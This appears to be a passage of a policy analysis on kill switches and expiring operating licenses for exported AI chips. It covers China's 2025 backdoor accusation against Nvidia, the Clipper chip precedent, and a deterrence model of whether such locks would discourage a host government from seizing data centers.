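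Chinese officials had other reasons for suspicion that month. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips to control devices remotely. The White House then published its AI Action Plan, which proposed using "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" could have reinforced any suspicion in Beijing that the chips already had such features.

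Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice the Cyberspace Administration of China issued on 31 July. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. As its evidence, the regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". It gave no test results or description of how a shutdown would work, and it does not appear to have published any since.

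"Mature" is also a weaker claim than some English coverage suggested, because a technology can be ready for use without being in the product. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, likewise said in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the technologies had "matured". But Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a news report saying the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" and a remote shutdown. CNAS had written in January 2024 that leading chips already had many of the features a lock would need, and the regulator may have had research of that kind in mind.

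A hidden switch in the H20 seems unlikely. Congress would probably not have needed a bill to require location checks if the chips already had them. Chinese laboratories could also take apart as many H20s as they liked, and Beijing would have had good reason to publicize any switch they found.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimated that Nvidia could expect to pay at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

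Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. A spokesperson told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

### Reber's objections to built-in controls

Nvidia published a longer answer on 5 August, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber, the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber was addressing both the US and Chinese governments, since he denied that kill switches existed and argued against American proposals to require them.

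The most detailed reply is *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. It defends location checks but agrees with Nvidia about kill switches, so the best arguments for locks have to come from the designs themselves. The group also overstates the bill by saying that it forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add one, and Congress could require one in a later law.

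Reber calls a kill switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A mistake in Petrie's embedded off-switches would be permanent, but an update could correct a license check in firmware. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against embedded off-switches, the design that would best resist tampering in a host's laboratory. This tradeoff would be hard to avoid, because anything that lets the maker change a lock later also gives the host something to attack.

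He also argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, while good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can bring a system down. Splitting the issuer's key among several signers would partly address this. Nvidia's firmware-signing key is already a comparable weak point, since a thief could use it to sign firmware that disabled any GPU that ran it. But Nvidia can lock that key away between releases. A license issuer's key would be harder to protect because it would be in constant use, with weekly renewals for 35,000 chips requiring about 5,000 signatures a day.

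Reber's warning that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" applies most clearly to remote shutdown. Anyone who stole the key for signing shutdown commands could stop chips in every data center they could reach. Someone who stole the key for signing expiring licenses could mainly keep chips running, which would hurt the exporter more than the customer. To stop an honest customer's chips, an attacker would usually have to block renewals until the current licenses ran out. With 30-day licenses, that would take weeks, and the operator would probably notice.

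Petrie's firmware design has an exception, because its license numbers can only rise. An attacker who had the key and could load files onto a chip might give it a license with the highest possible number, and the chip would then reject every genuine license. This security feature could therefore introduce a new way to break the product, though the designer could prevent the attack by making the firmware refuse large jumps in the number or by using nonces.

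Reber makes a similar point with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read data they weren't allowed to access. Those flaws were accidental, and a lock could contain accidental flaws too. He also lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs. Those examples are less relevant because the main proposals concern data-center accelerators, although a hospital may well rent computing from a data center.

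The objection about trust in American technology is the hardest to answer. The summons supports it, because Chinese regulators reacted to proposals and rumors before anyone had built a lock. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), argues that each new layer of monitoring or conditions can shorten the time American companies keep their influence over China's AI industry. Buyers who feel watched have more reason to develop their own computing.

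The CAIS Action Fund replies that without location checks, the United States must either refuse sales to risky countries or tolerate smuggling. On this view, checks make more exports possible. Locks could do the same if a government would otherwise get no chips at all. But a buyer who accepts a lock only because it has no alternative will keep looking for an alternative, and when it finds one, the exporter will lose both the sale and the lock.

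### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to protect communications such as phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept copies so that investigators with legal authorization could decrypt the conversations. The encryption method was secret. Security experts and privacy advocates objected that the arrangement weakened everyone's security, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

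In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the government's access to calls encrypted with the Clipper chip. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need in order to find the right key. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt.

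Blaze's method was a reusable bypass, since it worked on any Clipper chip without physical alteration. It is good evidence that a capable agency can make a basic mistake in designing a control. It gives weaker support to Reber's claim that such controls expose honest users to attack, because it helped users escape surveillance.

An operating license differs from Clipper because the issuer needs no access to the customer's data. The designers could also publish the whole mechanism. The CAIS Action Fund makes similar arguments for location checks, adding that they need only a software update, whereas Clipper required new hardware. The software-update argument would also apply to a firmware lock, but not to embedded off-switches or a sealed flexHEG device.

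The comparison works better for the politics. In both cases a government could hold a key to a machine that someone else owns, and it has to persuade people to buy the machine anyway. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that some policy experts worry requiring location checks could lead to more intrusive controls later. Foster's plan to revive operating licenses makes that worry look reasonable.

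### Phones, cars and the meaning of user control

Some supporters of kill switches point to phones, which their owners can find or erase remotely. Reber answers that these features are optional software that the user controls. He compares a GPU with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The CAIS Action Fund used this distinction against Nvidia, arguing that location software would pass Reber's own test if it were transparent and under the chip owner's control. Nvidia has since made its software mandatory for foreign businesses that rent out GPUs.

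Whoever holds the chips must not control the lock, because a host that seized them could then renew its own licenses. But the owner can control it, and in that case the phone comparison works better than Reber allows. Activation Lock is useful because the owner keeps control of the lock after a thief takes the phone. An American cloud company with its own accelerators in Riyadh could similarly sign their licenses itself, without giving Nvidia or the US government a key. Washington might still be able to make the company refuse a renewal, but the arrangement would protect the company's chips much as Activation Lock protects a phone.

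Reber's car comparison fits better when a foreign ministry or company buys the chips outright and the seller keeps the power to disable them. Even that has some precedent, since some American lenders fit the cars they finance with devices that prevent the engine from starting if the borrower misses payments. However, the lender has a claim on the car until the borrower repays the loan, while a chipmaker that has been paid in full has no claim on the chips.

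### Whether a disclosed license is a backdoor

The CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system. By that definition, an operating license is not a backdoor if its design is public and the sales contract explains when the issuer may refuse to renew it. Reber's wording is consistent with that conclusion, since he objects to controls that can disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". Such a license would still be a kill switch in effect, and the buyer's consent would mean less if no other supplier had comparable chips.

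Disclosure also can't prove that a chip has no secret shutdown function, so a contract describing a public one will not reassure a suspicious government. That government would need to inspect the design and compare it with the chips it received, as the flexHEG proposals would allow.

Buyers of Nvidia's accelerators already have to trust the company a good deal, because secure boot and rollback protection let it decide which firmware will run. Secure boot would not stop Nvidia from releasing an update with a license check, although the company would have to persuade the owner to install it. Its denial of kill switches therefore applies only to the firmware it has chosen to write.

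Nvidia has also sold products with restrictions that customers were not supposed to remove, including its limit on cryptocurrency mining and the license checks in its virtual-GPU software. Neither let Nvidia shut down a data center, but both make it hard to argue that a disclosed restriction beyond the user's control is wrong in principle.

Reber's strongest remaining objection to a disclosed, expiring license is that an honest customer would get a less reliable chip and depend on the issuer's continued goodwill, while the benefits would go mainly to the exporter, or to an owner whose chips are in someone else's country. A discount, insurance or access to better chips might compensate the customer, but Reber is right that the customer would be giving something up.

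Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this case, because it was trying to restart H20 sales when its chips came under suspicion. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chipmakers profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. According to Foster, Nvidia was privately more willing to accept location checks than its trade association was. Companies that sell location technology have the opposite interest, because a legal requirement would bring them customers. The technical arguments are easier to check than either side's predictions about what buyers will accept.

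### Chinese purchases after the summons

Reber's assurances did not persuade Beijing. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged its use for government and national-security work, including such work by private companies.

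In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which by one estimate is six times as powerful as the H20. Formal rules followed in January 2026. They require the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff. This stop is unlikely to reassure buyers who worry about tampering.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers by July, but another Commerce official still described shipments as "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

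China began to let some H200s in over the summer. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

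Nvidia stopped shipping them soon afterward. Nvidia executive Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, because $2.4 billion for that many would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 sells for. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

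### Distrust of American control and support for Chinese chips

Beijing may have limited these purchases because it feared a hidden switch, feared losing its supply, or wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers. The notices about the H20 fit the first explanation fairly well, since a government that suspected that a chip enabled spying or foreign control would start by removing it from official and military work.

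The later restrictions look more like industrial policy. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the importing company also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. Those purchases would not remove a backdoor from the Nvidia chips, although they would give the company other chips to use if the Nvidia ones stopped working.

Chinese officials also reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. That could be a precaution, since an interruption would damage a live service more than a training run. But it also steers demand to Chinese manufacturers where they can already meet it, while letting customers import the chips those manufacturers can't yet make.

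Chinese buyers had reason to fear losing their supply of H20 chips even without a hidden kill switch. The US government banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, which showed them how easily it could reverse its policy. American officials made matters worse by saying publicly that H20 sales would help hold back Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks.

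Chinese companies don't seem very worried about a shutdown. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. But these chips had no known lock, so the demand for them doesn't show what the companies would pay for chips that had one.

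On balance, concern about supply and support for domestic manufacturers explain China's behavior better than a sincere belief that the H20 had a kill switch. But a real lock would give Beijing a documented feature to cite instead of an accusation it could not substantiate, and would strengthen officials who already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

### European, Indian and Gulf views

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, used the same phrase about American technology when she said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). She was presenting measures to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers of cloud services and chips, but her remark mainly concerned the cloud.

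The European fear grew out of a case at the International Criminal Court. After the Trump administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to Fortune's *European Union launches new tech sovereignty package* (2026). The cutoff did not involve a hidden circuit. Chavez's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026) explains that American sanctions and export controls can require a company to cut off a foreign customer whatever its contract says. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone. The government later reversed the order. Tech Policy Press' *Washington could activate a kill switch to terminate European access* calls a complete American cutoff of Europe unlikely but the concern understandable.

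Chavez notes that even a European-owned cloud company may depend on American chips and software. At present, it has some protection if it owns the chips, because an American order can stop new deliveries and updates but can't shut down hardware already installed. An operating license would remove that protection. European governments that want to escape the legal kill switch by owning more hardware would therefore have a strong reason to refuse chips that need American license renewals.

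The United States has given up a comparable power before. It used to deliberately degrade the civilian GPS signal, but stopped in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites without that ability. Chavez would like Washington to show similar restraint with AI, cutting off an ally only for specified reasons, normally after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and keeping essential public services running. An operating license could include the same conditions, though they would somewhat weaken its protection against seizure.

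Indian officials have expressed concern mostly about AI models and cloud services. ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026) reported warnings from senior officials and technology experts that Indian companies could lose access to clouds they do not own. News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets NVIDIA team on sovereign GPUs* (2026) reported that India's technology minister discussed "sovereign GPUs" with Nvidia in January 2026 and praised a small Nvidia computer that works without the internet. Working offline would not protect such a computer from an expiring license.

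The UAE also wants national control of its AI systems, but has been more willing to accept American supervision. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes a plan by G42 to build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centers. Jacob Helberg, a senior American official, said the approach could be "unprecedented". Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces G42's interest in secure systems partly to the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad. The UAE saw that law as a threat to its control over its data.

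Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a lock. G42's plan is only modest evidence that they would, because G42 would run the monitoring itself, and letting Washington see how it uses its chips is a much smaller concession than letting Washington stop them. American officials have given the UAE what they call an "ironclad" promise of continued access to chips as long as it keeps to the security terms. With a lock, the UAE would need that promise to hold at every renewal, including for chips it had already paid for.

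## When a lock would deter seizure

A government deciding whether to seize a data center will weigh the potential gains against the potential losses. Deterrence by punishment adds to the losses, for instance through sanctions or an end to chip sales, while deterrence by denial ensures that even a successful seizure yields little of value. Snyder (1961) drew this distinction for military strategy in *Deterrence and Defense*, and Yamashita applies it to NATO in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. The alliance could station enough troops in West Germany to stop a Soviet advance (denial) or threaten to answer one with nuclear weapons (punishment).

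A lock is a form of denial. It leaves the host with hardware that won't run, but doesn't otherwise hurt the host. Banks hide dye packs among banknotes for a similar reason, so that a robber is left with stained money.

The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a simple condition for deterrence to work. Applied to a seizure, it reads:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > chance of success × benefit of success

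Sanctions deter seizure by punishing it, while locks deter it by making the seized chips less useful. The threat of punishment is often weak when a seizure is quick. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) described Russian "jab and grab" land incursions, meant to stay below the level that would provoke American retaliation. A raid on a data center could be over in a day, and Washington would then have to decide whether some lost computers justified a break with an oil producer that cooperates with it on defense. An expiring license does not depend on that decision if renewals stop by default.

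### The value of seized chips

A simple model shows how much a lock could take away. The host uses the chips until their licenses expire, waits until it has a bypass, and then uses whatever share of the chips it has recovered:

G = v × ∫[0 to L] e^(−dt) dt + q × v × ∫[T to H] e^(−dt) dt − C

- G: the host's gain in dollars.
- v: the yearly value of the chips' computing at the moment of seizure.
- t: the time since the seizure, in years.
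- d: the rate at which that value falls as newer chips appear.
- L: how long the chips can run on the licenses they already hold.
- q: the share of chips the host gets working again.
- T: when those chips start working again.
- H: when the chips are no longer worth running.
- C: what the host spends on the bypass.

The expression e^(−dt) is the fraction of the original value left after t years, where e is about 2.718. If d is 0.3, a chip's computing is worth 74 percent of its original value after one year and 30 percent after four. Each integral adds up those fractions over a period, and has a simple solution:

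∫[a to b] e^(−dt) dt = (e^(−da) − e^(−db)) ÷ d

Suppose the host seizes 100,000 chips, each providing computing worth $2 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so v is about $1.75 billion. Let d be 0.3 and H four years, and ignore C for now. These inputs are illustrative.

Without a lock, the first integral covers all four years and equals 2.33, so the host gains 2.33 × $1.75 billion, or about $4.1 billion. With 30-day licenses, the first integral falls to 0.08, which is worth $0.14 billion. If the bypass works after one year, the second integral is 1.47, which is worth $2.57 billion for the full set of chips. Recovering half the chips would add $1.28 billion, and recovering 5 percent would add $0.13 billion.

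Two dollars an hour is well below current rents. In early December 2026, an Nvidia B200 rented for $8.92 an hour according to the price-index company Ornn and $6.62 according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (TechCrunch, republished in Ukrainian by InternetUA as *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, 2026). Even the older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in October and was advertised at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At $7 an hour, v rises to $6.1 billion.

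| Licenses and chips recovered after a year | Gain at $2 an hour | Gain at $7 an hour | Share of the unlocked gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | $4.1 billion | $14.3 billion | 100% |
| 30-day licenses, 50% recovered | $1.4 billion | $5.0 billion | 35% |
| 30-day licenses, 5% recovered | $0.27 billion | $0.95 billion | 7% |
| 180-day licenses, 5% recovered | $0.93 billion | $3.3 billion | 23% |

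The higher figure applies to a host that could rent out the chips or would otherwise pay market rates itself. A host that had to find customers would probably earn less, because many companies would avoid a seized site and the host would have to pay for electricity and staff. Selling AI services instead might not help. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that prices for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose.

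### What changes the result most

The share of chips that the host recovers usually matters more than the length of the licenses. If the bypass arrives after a year, each extra percentage point of chips recovered benefits the host about as much as five more days on the licenses. Cutting recovery from 50 to 5 percent therefore reduces the host's gain more than cutting licenses from 180 days to 30. Once a lock is hard to break, however, the license becomes the host's main source of computing, providing 86 percent of the gain in the last row of the table.

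A lock that only delays use of the chips achieves much less. If it held for two months, as the one on the Polish trains did, and then failed on every chip, the host would keep about 97 percent of the unlocked value. If it held for a year, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did, the host would keep two-thirds.

The value of q can also represent a probability. A 5 percent recovery could mean that technicians slowly unlock one chip in twenty, or that the host has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a reusable bypass and unlocking them all. The average gain is the same, but a government willing to gamble might prefer the second.

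The assumption about falling value is harder to check, because rents have recently moved both ways. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks GPU prices, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for all chips in 2025, then rose 15 to 20 percent in 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports later Silicon Data figures, in which short-term B200 rents rose 28 percent between May and November. Rents on two-year contracts rose only 14 percent, which suggests that customers expect the shortage to ease.

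The chip shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, but Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the company's data showed only one small drop, around the time the remote access rule took effect.

Long-term contract prices provide another check on d. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that customers with contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. If rents fell at the assumed rate of d = 0.3, the average rent over five years would be 52 percent of the starting rent, close to the top of that range. The bottom of the range would imply a rate of about 0.8. The real rate is probably lower than these contracts imply, because customers get part of the discount for committing to five years.

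Falling rents change the dollar value of seized chips much more than they change the share of that value the host keeps when the chips are locked. With 30-day licenses and half the chips recovered, the host keeps 40 percent of the unlocked value if rents never fall and 28 percent if d is 0.8. With 5 percent recovered, it keeps between 6 and 9 percent.

Rents matter more once the model includes the cost of a bypass. At the earlier illustrative cost of $4,000 per chip, trying to unlock 100,000 chips would cost $400 million. If only 5 percent of attempts succeeded, the recovered chips would be worth $128 million at a rent of $2 an hour, and the host would lose money. At $7 an hour they would be worth $449 million, and the host would make a small profit. By raising rents, a chip shortage therefore makes the chips more tempting to seize and a given lock less of an obstacle.

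Denial and punishment also reinforce each other. Suppose the host is sure it can take the building but sees only a 30 percent chance that Washington will carry out its threats. At $7 an hour, penalties would have to cost the host about $48 billion to deter it from taking unlocked chips. With 30-day licenses and 5 percent recovery, $3.2 billion would be enough. So even if a lock left seizure profitable, it could make a fairly modest threat sufficient to deter the host.

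### Knowledge and belief

A lock can deter only a host that knows about it. A secret lock might make seized chips useless, but the host would discover it only after taking the building from the owner. If the secret came out earlier, it would confirm the suspicion China voiced in 2025 that Nvidia's chips had hidden kill switches. Publishing the design is much less risky for the exporter, because a lock based on public-key signatures requires only the signing key to be secret.

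The host also has to believe that the lock will work. Suppose the true recovery rate is 5 percent, but the host's engineers tell their government to expect 50 percent. At $7 an hour, the government seizes the chips expecting $5 billion and gets less than $1 billion. The lock has limited the damage but failed to deter the seizure. A weak lock that the host believed was strong could deter seizure until somebody published a bypass.

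Research on crime gives some reason to think that certainty matters more than severity. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) reviews studies of how the risk of sanctions affects rule-breaking and finds that the perceived certainty of punishment influences people most. The comparison is loose, because governments differ from individual offenders and the review concerns punishment. But it suggests that an exporter should focus more on removing doubt that the chips will stop working than on making the lock sound severe.

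Public testing would be the most convincing way to remove that doubt. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws and recommended that the US government match export permissions to a chip's security features. The exporter could also let a few chips in the host's data center expire on schedule while local engineers watched. Letting those engineers try to break sample chips would be more persuasive than this demonstration if they failed, but it would give them a head start on bypassing the lock.

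A lock that the exporter has installed but not switched on would deter seizure less than an active one. CNAS saw an advantage in building the necessary features into powerful chips, because governments could then wait to use them until a threat appeared. But a threat of seizure may appear only on the day of the raid, which would be too late.

The host's belief about whether the exporter will give in matters as much as its belief about whether the lock can be bypassed. Suppose the host has no bypass but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the exporter will resume renewals after three months. It can expect about 39 percent of the unlocked value, slightly more than if its technicians recovered half the chips after a year. An exporter with a history of settling such disputes quickly could therefore weaken the deterrent even if the lock can't be bypassed.

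### A host that plans ahead

A host could start work on the bypass years before the seizure, rather than around the time of it, as assumed in the table. It could lawfully buy a few chips of the same model, or study those its own ministries use, without alerting the exporter. If it had a bypass for half the chips ready when the 30-day licenses expired, it would keep 52 percent of the unlocked value instead of 35 percent. If the bypass worked on every chip, the lock would make no difference.

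Stockpiled licenses have a similar effect. A host with a year's supply would keep 40 percent of the unlocked value even if it later recovered only 5 percent of the chips. An issuer can prevent most stockpiling but can do little about research on chips the host already owns.

Even a short license might be long enough for a host with one urgent project. A hundred thousand chips can do 72 million chip-hours of work in 30 days, more than three times what Meta's 16,000 GPUs could do in 54 days of training Llama 3. In the model, every hour has the same value at the start, but a government that wanted to train one military AI model, or analyze a mass of intercepted messages before a war, might get most of what it wanted in the first month.

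### What a lock leaves for the taking

The model covers only the value of the chips' computing. Suppose the building, its cooling and its electricity supply were worth another $2 billion to the host. At $7 an hour, with 30-day licenses and 5 percent recovery, the lock would then leave the host with 18 percent of what it would gain in total without a lock, instead of 7 percent. A government that already had plenty of power and land would value these facilities less.

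Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could be worth more than the chips' computing power. They are files, so the host could copy them to chips elsewhere, and a lock on the seized accelerators would not affect the copies. Weights are safer when stored encrypted, but the accelerators have to decrypt them to use them. A data center that runs a leading company's newest model could therefore be worth seizing even if every chip stopped the same day.

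Some governments might seize a site without wanting to use the chips. A host could do so to keep an American company or a neighboring country from using the site, perhaps at the request of another power. It could achieve this by cutting the electricity, and a lock that stopped the chips would help it.

The host might also seize the chips to bargain with them. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking something by force from bargaining, in which one side has to make the other prefer an acceptable outcome. To a host that wants to bargain, the chips are worth whatever their owner would give up to get them back. An expired license barely reduces that value, because the owner can renew the licenses once it recovers the chips. With a d of 0.3, the owner would lose 37 percent of the computing it could have had over the chips' four years if the standoff lasted a year. That loss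 puts more pressure to settle on the owner than on a host that never planned to use the chips.

A tamper response would not help much either, since the host would leave the enclosures closed. Insurance might help more, because an insured owner could afford to wait.

### How a lock could make things worse

A lock could bring a seizure forward. If the US government announced that all new chips would need operating licenses and that existing ones would get a firmware lock within a year, a host already considering seizure would have a reason to act before the update arrived. Installing the lock secretly would avoid this, but the host has to know about the lock to be deterred by it.

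The same problem could arise whenever renewals looked doubtful. Suppose a Gulf state company lawfully uses half of a site's 100,000 chips and an American tenant uses the rest. During a trade dispute, the company's government comes to believe that Washington will refuse the next renewal for the whole site. The government now expects to lose the company's half anyway, so the threat of losing it no longer deters seizure. Seizing the site would at least give the government the tenant's chips until their licenses expire, and something to bargain with. An exporter that uses renewals as leverage in unrelated disputes therefore weakens the lock's protection against seizure.

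A lock also gives governments that don't intend to seize chips a reason to look for a bypass. A country that depended on American renewals might pay for this research in case a future president withheld them. Once it had spent the money, the cost would no longer affect any later decision about seizure. If $400 million had bought a reusable bypass, the next government could gain $14.3 billion from seizure, the same as if the chips had no lock, with no further research cost.

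A lock could drive buyers to other suppliers. Chinese companies have partly switched already, under pressure from Beijing. Losing buyers would improve denial by leaving fewer American chips to seize, but it would weaken punishment, because the threat to stop selling chips works only on a country that still wants them.

A lock could make seizure more rewarding if exporters trusted it too much. Both CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues see broader exports as a benefit of controls built into chips, because governments could allow sales they would otherwise refuse. O'Gara and colleagues add that regulators might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. That caution is justified for seizure. If a lock cut the host's gain per chip to 35 percent of its previous level but persuaded the exporter to send three times as many chips, the host's total gain from seizing them would be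 105 percent of what it was before.

### The case for a lock

Advocates of locks have mostly been concerned about smuggling and dangerous AI development, but some of their arguments also apply to seizure. Petrie expects economic and strategic pressure to place powerful chips in countries with limited oversight, where theft is a risk. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using licensing when dealing with less trusted parties.

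The argument for using a lock against a host government is that it would still deter seizure when other threats no longer did. Most Gulf governments already have much to lose from a seizure. The first two OpenAI buildings account for only 4 percent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, so a government that seized them would put the American chips for the other 96 percent at risk. But a government that had already broken with Washington, or was under heavy sanctions for another reason, would have few future deliveries to protect, so only being denied use of the seized chips would still affect its decision. A lock could also reassure an owner that, even if a seizure went ahead, a hostile government could not keep using its chips for years.

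A breakable lock can still help deter seizure. In the 30-day example, it removes about two-thirds of the host's gain even if half the chips are working again after a year.

### The case against

Published objections to locks, including Reber's for Nvidia, mainly concern security and buyers' trust. Much of the case against locks as a deterrent is that nobody has shown that a complete lock can withstand serious attack. Deterrence depends on what the host believes, and until a lock has passed that test, the host may conclude that it can find a bypass.

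A lock would also cost the owner money every year, even if no seizure ever happened. If 100,000 chips renting at $7 an hour faced a 1 percent annual chance of seizure, and a lock halved it, the owner's expected loss would fall by about $71 million a year, or 1.2 percent of the $6.1 billion the chips earn. Just over four days of extra outages a year, or a 1.2 percent discount to customers who disliked the lock, would cancel that benefit. The US government might accept a higher cost, because it would also want to stop whoever seized the chips from using them.

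If the yearly chance of seizure were 10 percent, the same lock would be worth $714 million a year to the owner, more than even a month of outages would cost. But an owner who believed the risk was that high would probably not build there, even with a lock.
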